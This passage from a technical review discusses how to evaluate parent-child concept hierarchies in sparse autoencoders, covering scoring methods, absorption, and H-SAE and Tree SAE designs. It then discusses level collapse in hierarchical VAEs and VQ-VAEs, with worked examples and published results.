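### The seven scores

Grandien and colleagues list seven properties that a hierarchy of general and specific concepts should have, and they define a score for each that doesn't require labels.

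| Score | Computed for | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each latent | Average similarity between the inputs on which it fires, weighted by firing strength |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Each link | 1 if the parent's monosemanticity is lower than the child's, otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | Each parent | Average similarity between its children's typical inputs |
| Activation implication | Each link | Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
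| Activation dominance | Each link | Among inputs where both fire, the share on which the parent fires at least as strongly |
| Refinement frequency | Each parent | Share of its firings on which at least one child fires |
| Conditional correlation | Each parent | Rank correlation between its strength and its strongest child's, on inputs where a child fires |

The formula for monosemanticity is

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \tilde f(x)\,\tilde f(y)\,\cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big)}{\sum_{x,y} \tilde f(x)\,\tilde f(y)} ,$$

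where $\tilde f$ is the latent's firing strength rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $e(x)$ is an image encoder's vector for input $x$. A dog latent should score higher than an animal latent, because pictures of dogs resemble each other more than pictures of animals do. The abstractness score relies on this by treating low monosemanticity as a sign of a general concept.

To check that assumption, Grandien and colleagues applied the scores to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose classes form a known hierarchy. They used class membership in place of a latent's firing and found that the parent had lower monosemanticity than its child in 94% of the true links, so the score works when every node is a real concept.

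The abstractness score can fail when some nodes are noise. A latent that fires on an arbitrary mix of images has low monosemanticity, as a general concept does, so any coherent child placed under it gives the link an abstractness score of 1. Grandien and colleagues therefore advise checking first that the latents are coherent, then reading the abstractness and sibling scores, which mean little for incoherent latents, and finally the firing scores, which mean little unless the links make sense.

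Some of the properties are expected but not required. For example, an animal latent may fire with no child active because the SAE has no latent for the animal in the picture. The faithful pair in the dog example has a refinement frequency of only 0.33 because dogs are a third of the animals and "dog" is the only child.

Evaluating the SAEs with these scores took around 225 hours of GPU time, compared with about 65 to train them. Computing the monosemanticity score took the most time because it compares images in pairs.

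### One link scored by hand

Suppose a parent latent has one child, and the two fire on eight inputs as follows.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Child's strength | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The child fires on five inputs, 3 to 7, and the parent fires on four of those, so activation implication is 4/5 = 0.8. The parent fires on six inputs in total, and the child fires on four of those, so refinement frequency is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. On co-firing alone, the link looks reasonable, although the child fires once without the parent.

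However, the parent is at least as strong as the child on only two of the four inputs where both latents fire (inputs 3 to 6), so activation dominance is 0.5. Across inputs 3 to 7, the child's activation rises from 1 to 5 while the parent's falls from 4 to 0, so the conditional correlation is −1. This is soft absorption, in which the parent weakens as the child strengthens, and it becomes full absorption at input 7, where the parent stops firing.

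Grandien and colleagues' graph would not include this link. The parent is active for 10 of the child's total strength of 15, so $C_{ij}$ is 0.67, below the required 0.9. But if input 7 were missing from the data, $C_{ij}$ and implication would both be 1, while dominance would still be 0.5 and the correlation still −1. A link can therefore pass the strictest co-firing threshold even when its correlation is the lowest possible.

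Other rules would keep the link even with input 7 included. Bricken and colleagues introduced masked cosine similarity, which compares two latents' strengths only on inputs where one of them fires. Bussmann and colleagues adapted it to draw trees of latents. They compute the cosine on the inputs where the child fires, multiply it by the child's maximum strength divided by the parent's, and accept the link if the result is above 0.6. In the example, the cosine is 0.49 and the ratio is 5/4, so the link scores 0.62 and passes. They meant the ratio to give less weight to latents that barely fire, but here it lifts the score above the threshold because the child's maximum strength is greater than the parent's.

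### Results for six designs

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on the outputs or activations of three models that process images: CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Two of the SAEs are versions of Matryoshka. One, from Bussmann and colleagues, has nested sizes. The other has nested sparsity, which means it has to rebuild the input from its 64 strongest latents, again from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. EWG-SAE divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. In the H-SAE, from Muchane and colleagues, each general latent has its own small SAE.

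The results on CLIP, averaged over three training runs, are below. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents and an L0 of 64.

| Design | Variance unexplained | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.110 | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.136 | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 0.107 | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.112 | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
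| Matching pursuit | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE (graph fixed by design) | 0.115 | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

These differences in parent-child links could not have been predicted from the loss. The two Matryoshka versions differ by only 0.005 in unexplained variance, but one has 14 times as many parents as the other. Matching pursuit leaves 45% less variance unexplained than TopK but has no graph.

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels, and only the version with nested sparsity has many latents below the second. One of its graphs places several kinds of bird under "birds" and then roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken". It also places angels under "birds", presumably because they have wings. Even a plain TopK SAE, which has no term that encourages a hierarchy, produced links with good abstractness and sibling similarity.

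Its extra depth is less impressive than it looks. The gap in abstractness is clear only between the first and second levels, and about 1,700 of its latents overlap heavily with a sibling, meaning the two fire together on more than half of the inputs where either fires. These overlapping latents may be near-duplicates rather than different concepts, and they are common from the second level down. Duplicates can raise several scores at once because they fire together and closely resemble each other. An evaluator can catch many of them by computing $C_{ij}$ in both directions. A true parent often fires without a given child, so a high value both ways suggests two versions of one concept.

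Bussmann and colleagues' version with nested sizes did surprisingly badly. It had by far the lowest absorption on first letters, but here its latents were hardly more coherent than random groups of images, and its parents were no more general than its children. The results don't necessarily conflict, because one comes from text and the other from images, and they measure different things. The first-letter test measures whether a general latent fails to fire on cases it should cover, and an SAE can pass it without having any specific latents that fit well under the general one.

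#### Soft absorption in every design

Every design showed soft absorption. Each had many families with a negative conditional correlation, in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened. The average correlation was still above zero for every design, so in a typical family the parent and its strongest child rise together to some extent. TopK scored low on both dominance and correlation. The Matryoshka versions reduced full absorption but remained susceptible to soft absorption. The trends were much the same on all three image models, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the training method is the more likely cause. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent firing might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

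In some data, scaling the inputs may also cause a negative correlation. Suppose each input is $a + t\,d$, where $t$ measures how distinctive the dog is, and every input is scaled to length one before training. A faithful pair then fires at $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ for "animal" and $t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ for "dog". As $t$ goes from 0.5 to 2, the animal latent falls from 0.89 to 0.45 and the dog latent rises from 0.45 to 0.89. The conditional correlation is −1 although nothing has been absorbed. Grandien and colleagues centred and normalised their image embeddings, so if that step gave every embedding the same length, it could account for part of the effect.

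The cosine between the parent's and child's decoder directions can help distinguish soft absorption from a faithful pair. If soft absorption halves the animal latent's strength on dogs, the cosine is 0.45, while in a faithful pair it is zero whatever the scaling. *Tree SAE* measured this cosine on GPT-2 for pairs in which the parent always fires with the child. The average absolute value was 0.060 in a TopK SAE and 0.044 in the paper's own design. These values are much too low for widespread soft absorption, but unrelated latents also have a cosine near zero, and some of these pairs may well have been unrelated.

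#### The empty graph

Matching pursuit recovered a small synthetic hierarchy almost perfectly but produced an empty graph on CLIP. Grandien and colleagues attribute the empty graph to the method's step-by-step encoding, which, after fitting one latent, leaves little for a second latent with a similar direction to fit, so the two rarely fire together. This problem did not arise in the synthetic data because parent and child were exactly orthogonal.

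Full absorption would also produce an empty graph. If the dog latent already points along $a + d$, the encoder selects it first, and the animal latent is then unnecessary. The co-firing record alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

On Gemma-4, two of three training runs gave a graph with a single family. On CLIP, switching to masked cosine similarity produced a graph of about 500 latents, but parents fired only 12% of the times their children did, and the parent was more general than the child in only 3% of links. So the more lenient rule did not find a good hierarchy where the graph had been empty.

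### H-SAE: a hierarchy by construction

An H-SAE's encoder picks the 32 best general latents, and the small SAE under each of them then keeps one more specific latent, called a sublatent. The reconstruction is the sum of both levels. The training loss also includes the error of reconstructing from the general latents alone, at a tenth of the weight, so that they do more than route inputs to the right sublatents.

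Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B, collected on Wikipedia text in many languages. They conclude that H-SAEs reconstruct better than a TopK SAE, stay interpretable and learn a real hierarchy.

Muchane and colleagues' reconstruction comparison is fair on compute, since the extra level adds very little, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy reconstructs better at the same L0 and width. Both designs used 32 top-level latents per input, but the H-SAE adds a sublatent for each one, so up to 64 were active. The H-SAE also had far more latents in total, over a quarter of a million, because each of its about 16,000 general latents had 16 sublatents.

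Grandien and colleagues came closer to that comparison by using SAEs that all had nearly the same number of latents and the same L0, and they found that the H-SAE's advantage disappeared.

| Image model | Variance unexplained, TopK | Variance unexplained, H-SAE | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.110 | 0.115 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.203 | 0.265 | 30% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.192 | 0.217 | 13% |

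On Gemma-4, the H-SAE ranked worst of the six designs on unexplained variance but best on cosine similarity between inputs and reconstructions (0.945, compared with 0.899 for TopK).

The H-SAE's parent-child links did much worse, with an abstractness score close to zero. Random links would score about 0.5, so almost every parent was more specific than its children, the reverse of a hierarchy. An H-SAE scores highly on implication and refinement frequency whatever it has learned, because a child can't fire without its parent and a firing parent always selects a child.

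The H-SAE's child latents scored close to random images on monosemanticity, so even a loosely coherent parent scored higher. The parents' higher scores don't mean that the H-SAE learned a sensible tree with parents and children swapped. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the pictures that most strongly activated one of its children had no visible theme. Grandien and colleagues therefore attribute the fault more to poor child latents than to a poor hierarchy. Parent and child activation strengths were also poorly correlated, so the fixed links didn't prevent soft absorption.

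Sibling similarity could easily have hidden the problem. Two randomly chosen latents in the H-SAE had an average similarity of 0.85 on CLIP, compared with about 0.6 in the other designs. Siblings in the H-SAE would therefore average about 0.85 even if they were assigned to parents at random, so a raw score of 0.85 would be no evidence for the links.

#### Do the two studies conflict?

Muchane and colleagues rely mainly on examples to show that the design learns a hierarchy. An "airports" latent has sublatents for US airports, airport size and the word "airport". A latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". These examples show that some families make sense, but not how many do. Muchane and colleagues also chose text examples in which the sublatent fired strongly.

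The H-SAE paper's systematic tests don't check the parent-child links. The H-SAE showed less absorption than a TopK SAE on the first-letter test and used more similar sets of latents for the same sentence in different languages. Between English and French, for example, the sets of the eight strongest latents differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE. These results are good signs for the general latents, but they would be the same if the sublatents had been shuffled among the parents.

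The settings also differed. Grandien and colleagues' H-SAE had 361 general latents, of which 32 fire on each image, so an average one fires on about 9% of all images. In an H-SAE with 16,000 general latents, an average one fires on 0.2% of tokens. A concept that covers 9% of images is very broad, and 16 children may be too few to divide it sensibly. The H-SAE must still select one child every time the parent fires, even if none fits. The small SAE under each parent in Grandien and colleagues' model also worked in 16 dimensions, while Muchane and colleagues used four for the same number of children.

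So the near-zero score is strong evidence that building in the links doesn't by itself make them meaningful, but weaker evidence about the larger H-SAEs trained on text. Neither paper ran the seven scores on those models. Doing so would settle fairly directly whether their links are meaningful.

### When co-firing links unrelated latents

*Tree SAE* argues that a high coverage score isn't enough to establish a parent-child link, and gives two kinds of counterexample from SAEs trained on GPT-2 small.

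One involves a latent that fires on about 20% of all tokens and has no meaning the team could identify. It points close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. Most of the interpretable, less frequent latents fired only when it did, so by coverage it counted as the parent of nearly everything. Adjusting for how often it fires wouldn't remove these links, because a latent firing on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another latent's firings.

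This false parent would also pass several other tests. Its inputs are a broad mixture, so it would look more general than any coherent child. The ratio in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* would be high because its supposed children are mostly unrelated and rarely fire together. Grandien and colleagues' rule against latents with too many children would probably catch it, as would a check for low sibling similarity.

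In the other example, the parent fires on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays", and isn't unusually frequent. Two of its children by coverage are more specific cases of the same idea, but a third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fires on those words, though very weakly, and coverage counts any strength above zero. Requiring a minimum strength for the parent might exclude this pair, but weighting by the child's strength wouldn't, because the parent is the one firing weakly. The paper reports a similar false pair in a Matryoshka SAE, with coverage of at least 0.98.

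#### The reconstruction condition

The paper's remedy is to check directions as well as firing. It trains a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and treats the probe's direction $d^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a link is

$$S = \min\left(d^* \cdot w_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot w_{\text{parent}}\right),$$

where both $w$ are decoder directions of length one. A high score means that both latents help to build the child's concept. The time latent had high scores with its two genuine children and a much lower one with the political latent. For the latent that fires on 20% of tokens, the scores were low with all ten of the children checked.

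The dog example shows why coverage is still necessary. If $d^*$ points along $a + d$, both latents in the faithful pair have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. The absorbed pair also scores 0.71, because its dog latent has a cosine of 1 and its animal latent 0.71. Only coverage, which is 1 for the faithful pair and 0 for the absorbed pair, distinguishes them.

*Tree SAE* gives a real case in which direction alone leads to the wrong parent. The candidate parent for a "Monday" latent that ranked highest by similarity to the probe, above the time latent, was one that fires on "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as number prefixes. This prefix latent shares some spelling with "Monday", but it isn't a more general concept that includes it.

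The condition depends heavily on the probe. A probe only needs to separate dogs from everything else, and in the dog example $d$ alone does this, giving 1 on dogs and 0 on cats. The probe with the widest margin would use exactly that direction, so the animal latent would have a cosine of zero with the probe, and the test would reject a correct link. On real tokens, where most of the other inputs have nothing to do with animals, a trained probe will probably keep some of the animal direction. An evaluator should confirm this on a few links known to be right before trusting a low score.

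### Tree SAEs on GPT-2

The paper also introduces the Tree SAE, which builds coverage into the model. It arranges latents in two or four layers and assigns latents below the top layer to parents, though some have none. A child can fire only if its parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer together with those above it must rebuild the input. Training periodically moves children that never fire to parents whose inputs still have a large reconstruction error.

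An H-SAE gives every parent latent the same number of children and requires one of them to be active whenever the parent fires. In a Tree SAE, broad parents can have more children than narrow ones, and a parent can fire with no active child.

The team trained Tree, Matryoshka, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. They sampled 100 parents from the half of each SAE's latents that fired most often. They found the children through the tree or by masked cosine similarity, and counted a link as correct if parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more correct links than the others, even when the team ignored the tree and looked for children by co-firing.

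This test favours Tree SAEs. The paper argues mathematically that the gate and the layered loss together push a parent's direction towards the concepts of its children, which is what the test checks for. But the gate alone doesn't guarantee that a link will pass, and the paper acknowledges that some links in its trees fail the condition.

The top-five rule can also become stricter as an SAE gets wider. Suppose a wide SAE contains absorbed latents for dog breeds, each pointing along $a + d + b$, where $b$ distinguishes the breed. Each has a cosine of 0.82 with $a + d$, higher than the animal latent's 0.71. Five such latents would push the animal latent, the correct parent, out of the top five. The test is therefore safer for comparing designs of equal width than for comparing a narrow SAE with a wide one.

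The other measures don't favor Tree SAEs in this way. On the first-letter test, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well, and both had less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than the other two. So better structure doesn't always require a higher loss, although Tree SAEs had more latents that never fire.

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the four designs, measured by explained variance and by GPT-2's predictions. It also had the worst absorption and splitting, worse even than the plain TopK SAE, and its latents were the hardest to interpret. Its L0 only roughly matched that of the other designs, because the team set a maximum and let the encoder stop early. Even so, these results and the empty graph on CLIP make matching pursuit the clearest case on real models of a low loss without parent-child structure.

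### Objections to the scores

#### The graph decides what is scored

Except for the H-SAE, every score describes links selected by a rule that researchers chose. A threshold of 0.9 on co-firing almost guarantees a high implication score, so that score is little evidence about the SAE itself. Grandien and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by changing the threshold, leaving out the clean-up steps and switching to masked cosine similarity. The size of the graphs and several of the scores changed, but the comparison between designs stayed largely the same. Rankings are therefore more reliable than individual values, and a dominance of 0.6, for example, means little without knowing the rule used to select the links.

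*Tree SAE* compared four versions of masked cosine similarity by how many correct links each one found. The best version used only whether each latent was active, not how strongly it fired. On inputs where the child fires, this version equals the square root of coverage, so both measures rank pairs in the same order. The scaled version that Bussmann and colleagues used found the fewest correct links.

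The SAE's size may also matter. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that parents lost to splitting and absorption will return in sufficiently large SAEs. In the theory, a small SAE has one latent for a whole family, a medium one has a latent for each combination of parent and child, and a large one separates parent from child. The proof covers families with one parent and two children, with exactly one child active at a time, and assumes that the data include a wide range of parent and child strengths. Tests on Gemma Scope haven't shown the final stage, since absorption was still getting worse at a million latents. If the theory is right, a missing link may reflect the SAE's size rather than its design, which is a reason to build the graph at several widths.

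#### A child may rightly be stronger

Activation dominance assumes at least as much evidence for the general concept as for the specific one. Grandien and colleagues give a counterexample from their own bird graph, where "egg" is a child of "chicken". In a picture of an egg without a hen, the evidence for an egg may be much stronger than the evidence that a chicken laid it. They therefore treat dominance and correlation as averages to compare, not as rules for each input.

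Dominance also depends on scale. In the dog example, the faithful pair has a dominance of 1 because both latents fire at strength 1 and ties count in the parent's favour. If the part that sets dogs apart had a strength of 1.2, dominance would drop to 0 even though nothing would be wrong with either latent. Conditional correlation avoids this problem because it uses ranks, which stay the same when all of one latent's strengths are multiplied by a positive constant.

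#### Whether the model uses the link

A good link might still describe only the SAE, not the language model. To test whether directions for WordNet families affect the model, Zhang and colleagues added them to the activations of Pythia-160m. Adding the parent direction raised the model's preference for the correct category slightly, by 0.052, but adding a child direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect. The experiment confirmed that these directions matter for the family as a whole, but it couldn't show which one was the parent.

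#### People still have to look

Monosemanticity, abstractness and sibling similarity all depend on an image encoder, whose measure of similarity may not match a person's. The other four scores are based only on when and how strongly latents fire, so they can't show what the latents mean. In one of the CLIP graphs, the concept "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables beneath it. CLIP learned from captions, which use the same word for all three. This grouping may be correct if the aim is to describe CLIP, but it is an error if the aim is a hierarchy of things in the world. The evaluator's aim can't be determined from any of the scores.

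Wittenmayer and colleagues had five raters judge each of about 1,000 latents, and they report that the links were accurate. But the raters were asked how related the concepts were, so they could score a link between "dog" and "leash" highly even though a leash is not a kind of dog. A stricter study would show raters the two sets of inputs in random order, without saying which latent is the parent, and ask whether everything in one set is also an example of the concept in the other.

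## Check that each level of a multi-level model carries its share

An evaluator has to search an ordinary sparse autoencoder for general and specific latents. Some generative autoencoders, which can produce new data as well as rebuild their inputs, are built with separate levels, the top one meant for general content and the bottom one for detail. But as with the two levels of an H-SAE, the architecture guarantees only that the levels exist. Even when the reconstruction loss is low, a level may carry almost no information about the input, a failure known as level collapse, or it may carry the wrong information.

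### How the levels work

A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns an input into a probability distribution over codes, and its decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, give the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

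averaged over the data. Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for input $x$, $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the input, and $p(z)$ is the prior, the distribution from which the model draws codes when it generates new data. The first term measures reconstruction error. If the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, this term is the reconstruction loss apart from a scale factor and a constant. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the codes for this input depart from the prior. If it is zero for every input, the codes carry no information about the input.

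A hierarchical VAE has several levels of latent variables, from $z_L$ at the top to $z_1$ next to the data. To generate an image, it draws the top level first, then each lower level given the ones above. The KL divergence splits into one term per level:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_l \mid z_{>l}, x)\,\|\,p(z_l \mid z_{>l})\big).$$

Each term measures what a level adds to the levels above it. When the term is close to zero, the level has collapsed, which researchers usually call posterior collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the extreme form as zero mutual information between the data and the latent variables.

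A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) uses a codebook, a learned list of vectors. The encoder computes a vector for each position in an image or each stretch of sound, and the model replaces that vector with the nearest codebook entry. VQ-VAE-2 has a coarse grid of codes at the top and a finer grid at the bottom, each with its own codebook. Residual quantisation applies several codebooks to the same vector. The first entry approximates the vector, and each later entry approximates what remains after the earlier ones, much as in matching pursuit.

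"General" has a looser meaning here than in a hierarchy of concepts. Tschannen and colleagues describe the ideal as objects at several degrees of detail, followed by the attributes of those objects. In an image model, the top level may hold the overall layout and the bottom level the texture. Because fur, for example, is an attribute of a dog and not a kind of dog, even a model that divides its content as intended may have no parent and child features in the strict sense.

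### Sixteen items and three models

Suppose the data consist of 16 equally likely animals: four dogs, four cats, four birds and four fish. The three models below each have a top codebook with 4 entries and a bottom codebook with 16. In all three, the bottom code identifies the individual animal, so the decoder can rebuild every input exactly.

| | Empty top | Arbitrary top | True-group top |
|---|---|---|---|
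| Meaning of the top code | None (always the same entry) | A set of one dog, one cat, one bird and one fish | Dog, cat, bird or fish |
| Reconstruction loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-level perplexity | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Information shared with the individual animal | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Information shared with the true group | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Perplexity is the effective number of codes in use. If code $k$ occurs with frequency $p_k$, the perplexity is $2^H$, where $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ is the entropy in bits. Perplexity ranges from 1, when every input gets the same code, to the size of the codebook, when all codes are equally common.

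Shared information, or mutual information, is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With four equally likely groups, the uncertainty about which group an animal belongs to is 2 bits. The true-group code removes all of it, but the arbitrary code removes none, because each of its sets contains one animal from every group.

The loss is the same for all three models. Perplexity can identify the empty top level but cannot distinguish the arbitrary top from the true groups. Adding a KL term would not help either, because with a prior that matches how often each code occurs, the term totals 4 bits in every model. In the model with the empty top, the top contributes 0 bits and the bottom contributes 4. In the other two, the top contributes 2 bits and the bottom contributes another 2 once the top is known.

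Shrinking the bottom codebook to 4 entries solves only part of the problem. The bottom level can no longer distinguish all 16 animals, so a model with an empty top would make errors. But a model with the arbitrary top can still reach zero loss if its bottom code identifies the group. The bottom would then hold the general content and the top the detail, the reverse of what the designer wanted.

### Why the objective permits an unused level

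Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) prove in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* that the bottom level of a perfectly trained hierarchical VAE is enough to reproduce the data distribution. Their proof starts from the optimum of the VAE loss, where the model generates data with exactly the right frequencies and the encoder's distribution over codes equals the one that the prior and decoder imply.

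Now suppose we encode a real input, keep only the bottom-level code, and decode a new input from it. Because encoder and decoder agree perfectly, the new input follows the same distribution as the real data. Repeating this produces a chain of samples that converges to the data distribution, if the chain can reach every part of it. None of these steps uses the upper levels. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a three-level VAE trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and samples from the bottom level alone looked about as good as those from the whole model.

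The proof doesn't imply that the upper levels are empty. In the example with 16 animals, the bottom code is sufficient in all three models, even the one whose top level encodes the true groups. So excellent generated data are not evidence that the upper levels matter.

In a hierarchical VAE, each level is computed from the one above plus fresh random noise. In a second experiment in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues redrew the noise at one level while holding it fixed at the others. Nearly all the variation in the images came from the top level, and the lower levels changed only small local details. This is compatible with the first finding because the bottom variables contain everything passed down from above, although their own noise adds little. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish the information a level contains from the variation its own noise adds.

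#### Equal bounds with different amounts of information

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain more generally why the VAE loss is a poor guide to what a code contains. They call its reconstruction term the distortion $D$ and its KL term the rate $R$. The negative of their sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower limit on the log-probability that the model gives to the data. The information $I$ that the code holds about the input lies between two limits:

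$$H - D \;\le\; I \;\le\; R,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data. Storing one more unit of information and reducing distortion by one unit leaves $D + R$ unchanged. With sufficiently flexible networks, a whole line of models from $R = 0$ to $R = H$ has the same bound. At one end, the decoder ignores the code and generates plausible data by itself. At the other, the code holds everything.

Alemi and colleagues found models near both situations on MNIST. They trained one architecture with different weights $\beta$ on the KL term. Its decoder predicts each pixel from earlier ones. The values below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

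| Weight on the KL term | Distortion | Rate | ELBO | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 80.6 | 0.0004 | −80.6 | Unrelated to the input (an 8 came back as a 3) |
| 1.00 | 74.1 | 6.2 | −80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, different details |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 156 | −161 | Nearly perfect |

The bounds of the first two models differ by 0.3 nats, or 0.4%, yet one stores almost nothing and the other stores the identity of the digit. Their distortions differ by 6.5 nats, so their total losses are similar but their reconstruction losses are not. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately for this reason. But models with several levels can have the same total rate and still differ in what each level stores, because information can move from one level to another without changing the total. The three models of 16 animals have the same distortion and total rate.

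### Unused levels in trained models

In *Jukebox*, Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) describe an OpenAI music generator that compresses sound into codes at three levels, with one code for every 8, 32 or 128 audio samples. When they trained all three levels as one hierarchical VQ-VAE, the model hardly used the top level, which sometimes collapsed completely. Nearly all the information went through the bottom level, which had the most capacity.

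Dhariwal and colleagues measured how well the top codes alone could rebuild the sound, using the spectral error relative to the signal in decibels, where lower is better. A separate autoencoder for the top level scored −8.3 dB. The top level of the hierarchical model scored +2.9 dB, which is worse than the 0 dB that silence would score, although it had trained for twice as long. They suggest that the upper codes may have collapsed before the bottom level had learned to reconstruct well. Their final system used three separate autoencoders. The top level then carried information, but the training did not make the bottom codes refine the top ones.

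Very deep VAEs can still leave their top levels almost unused, even though their encoders work from the top level down, as the generator does, which was supposed to solve this problem. Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context*, found that the top five levels of a 29-level model trained on small photographs carried little or no information about the image. Only about 7% of the model's 105,000 latent variables varied noticeably with the input.

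Their experiments on MNIST show that adding levels can improve the loss without increasing the total information in the latent variables. They increased the number of levels from 4 to 10 and the number of latent variables from 490 to 1,225, while keeping the networks about the same size. The bound on the negative log-likelihood improved from 79.6 to 77.9. The average KL divergence per latent variable fell from 0.047 to 0.018, so the total stayed similar, at about 23 nats in the smallest model and 22 in the largest, but was spread over more variables.

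To remedy this, Kuzina and Tomczak replaced the top level with a fixed, heavily compressed version of the image. On the photographs, the new model scored 3.26 bits per dimension and the old one 3.28, where lower is better. The scores differ by only 0.6%, but there was a large difference at the top, because a single level now gave a reasonable reconstruction. This may not be a better hierarchy, though, since the compressed version keeps the smooth, large-scale parts of the image, like a blurred thumbnail, and nothing makes it sort images by what they show.

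*HQ-VAE* (Takida, Ikemiya and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexity at each level of VQ-VAE-2. On photographs of faces, with 512 codes at every level, it was 24.6 at the top, 41.3 in the middle and 310.1 at the bottom. The paper's own training method, which makes the choice of code random and reduces the randomness during training, raised these to 125.8, 398.7 and 441.3. It also reduced the squared error to about a fifth, so this comparison does not show that models with similar losses can differ in how much they use the top level.

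A level with a perplexity of 24.6 is underused but not empty, since that perplexity corresponds to 4.6 bits per position out of a possible 9. The same is true of VQ-VAE-2's top level on ImageNet, which had a perplexity of 106.8, or 6.7 bits.

#### Does a second level improve reconstruction?

If extra levels greatly improved reconstruction, a low loss would at least suggest that a model was using them. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (January 2026), Reyhanian and Wiskott tested whether extra levels improve reconstruction by comparing a two-level VQ-VAE with a single-level one on ImageNet. They gave both models the same total size of encoder output and the same number of codebook parameters. To prevent collapse, they initialized the codebooks from real encoder outputs, regularly reset unused codes, and tuned the number and length of the code vectors.

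The two-level model was better in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 dB in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error. With the largest codebooks and the shortest vectors, the two-level model scored 35.8 dB and the single-level model 35.3 dB. The mean squared errors were equal when rounded to three decimal places, but that rounding is coarse, since a difference of 0.3 to 0.5 dB means the single-level model had roughly 7% to 12% more squared error.

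Even this small advantage may not come from the hierarchy. In the largest setting, the two-level model stores 5,120 codes of 12 bits per image and the single-level model 4,096 codes of 13 bits. The two-level model can therefore store about 15% more bits, despite the matched budgets.

Reyhanian and Wiskott also trained a version in which the lower level depends on the upper one, a change that earlier work had found could move information into the upper level. Reconstruction accuracy did not measurably change. They conclude that the decoder benefits mainly from the total information, however it is divided between the levels. They didn't test whether either model had learned a meaningful hierarchy, and they leave open the possibility that several levels may help with other tasks, such as generating images.

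Collapse remains a problem in new systems. Bohra and Bohra (2026), in *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?*, used residual quantisation to give each product in a shop's catalogue a sequence of three codes. In their first runs, every product got the same first code. The other two levels used about 45 codes each, leaving about 2,000 of 16.8 million possible sequences. The training loss "did not clearly reveal this failure". *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such collapse becomes more likely with each added layer.

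### Four checks, in order

An evaluator can start with the cheapest check and stop early if a level is empty, because the later checks need something to examine.

#### Information per level

For a hierarchical VAE, one check is to compute the KL term of each level on held-out data. It also helps to count active units, the latent variables whose average value varies from input to input by more than a small threshold. Kuzina and Tomczak set this threshold at a variance of 0.01. For a VQ-VAE, one can compute the perplexity of each codebook and convert it to bits.

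A KL term near zero is strong evidence that a level has collapsed, but a large one is weaker evidence that the level carries information, because the rate it measures is only an upper limit on that information. A prior that fits the codes badly raises the rate without adding information. For a grid of codes, multiplying the bits per position by the number of positions also gives only an upper limit, since neighbouring codes may carry some of the same information.

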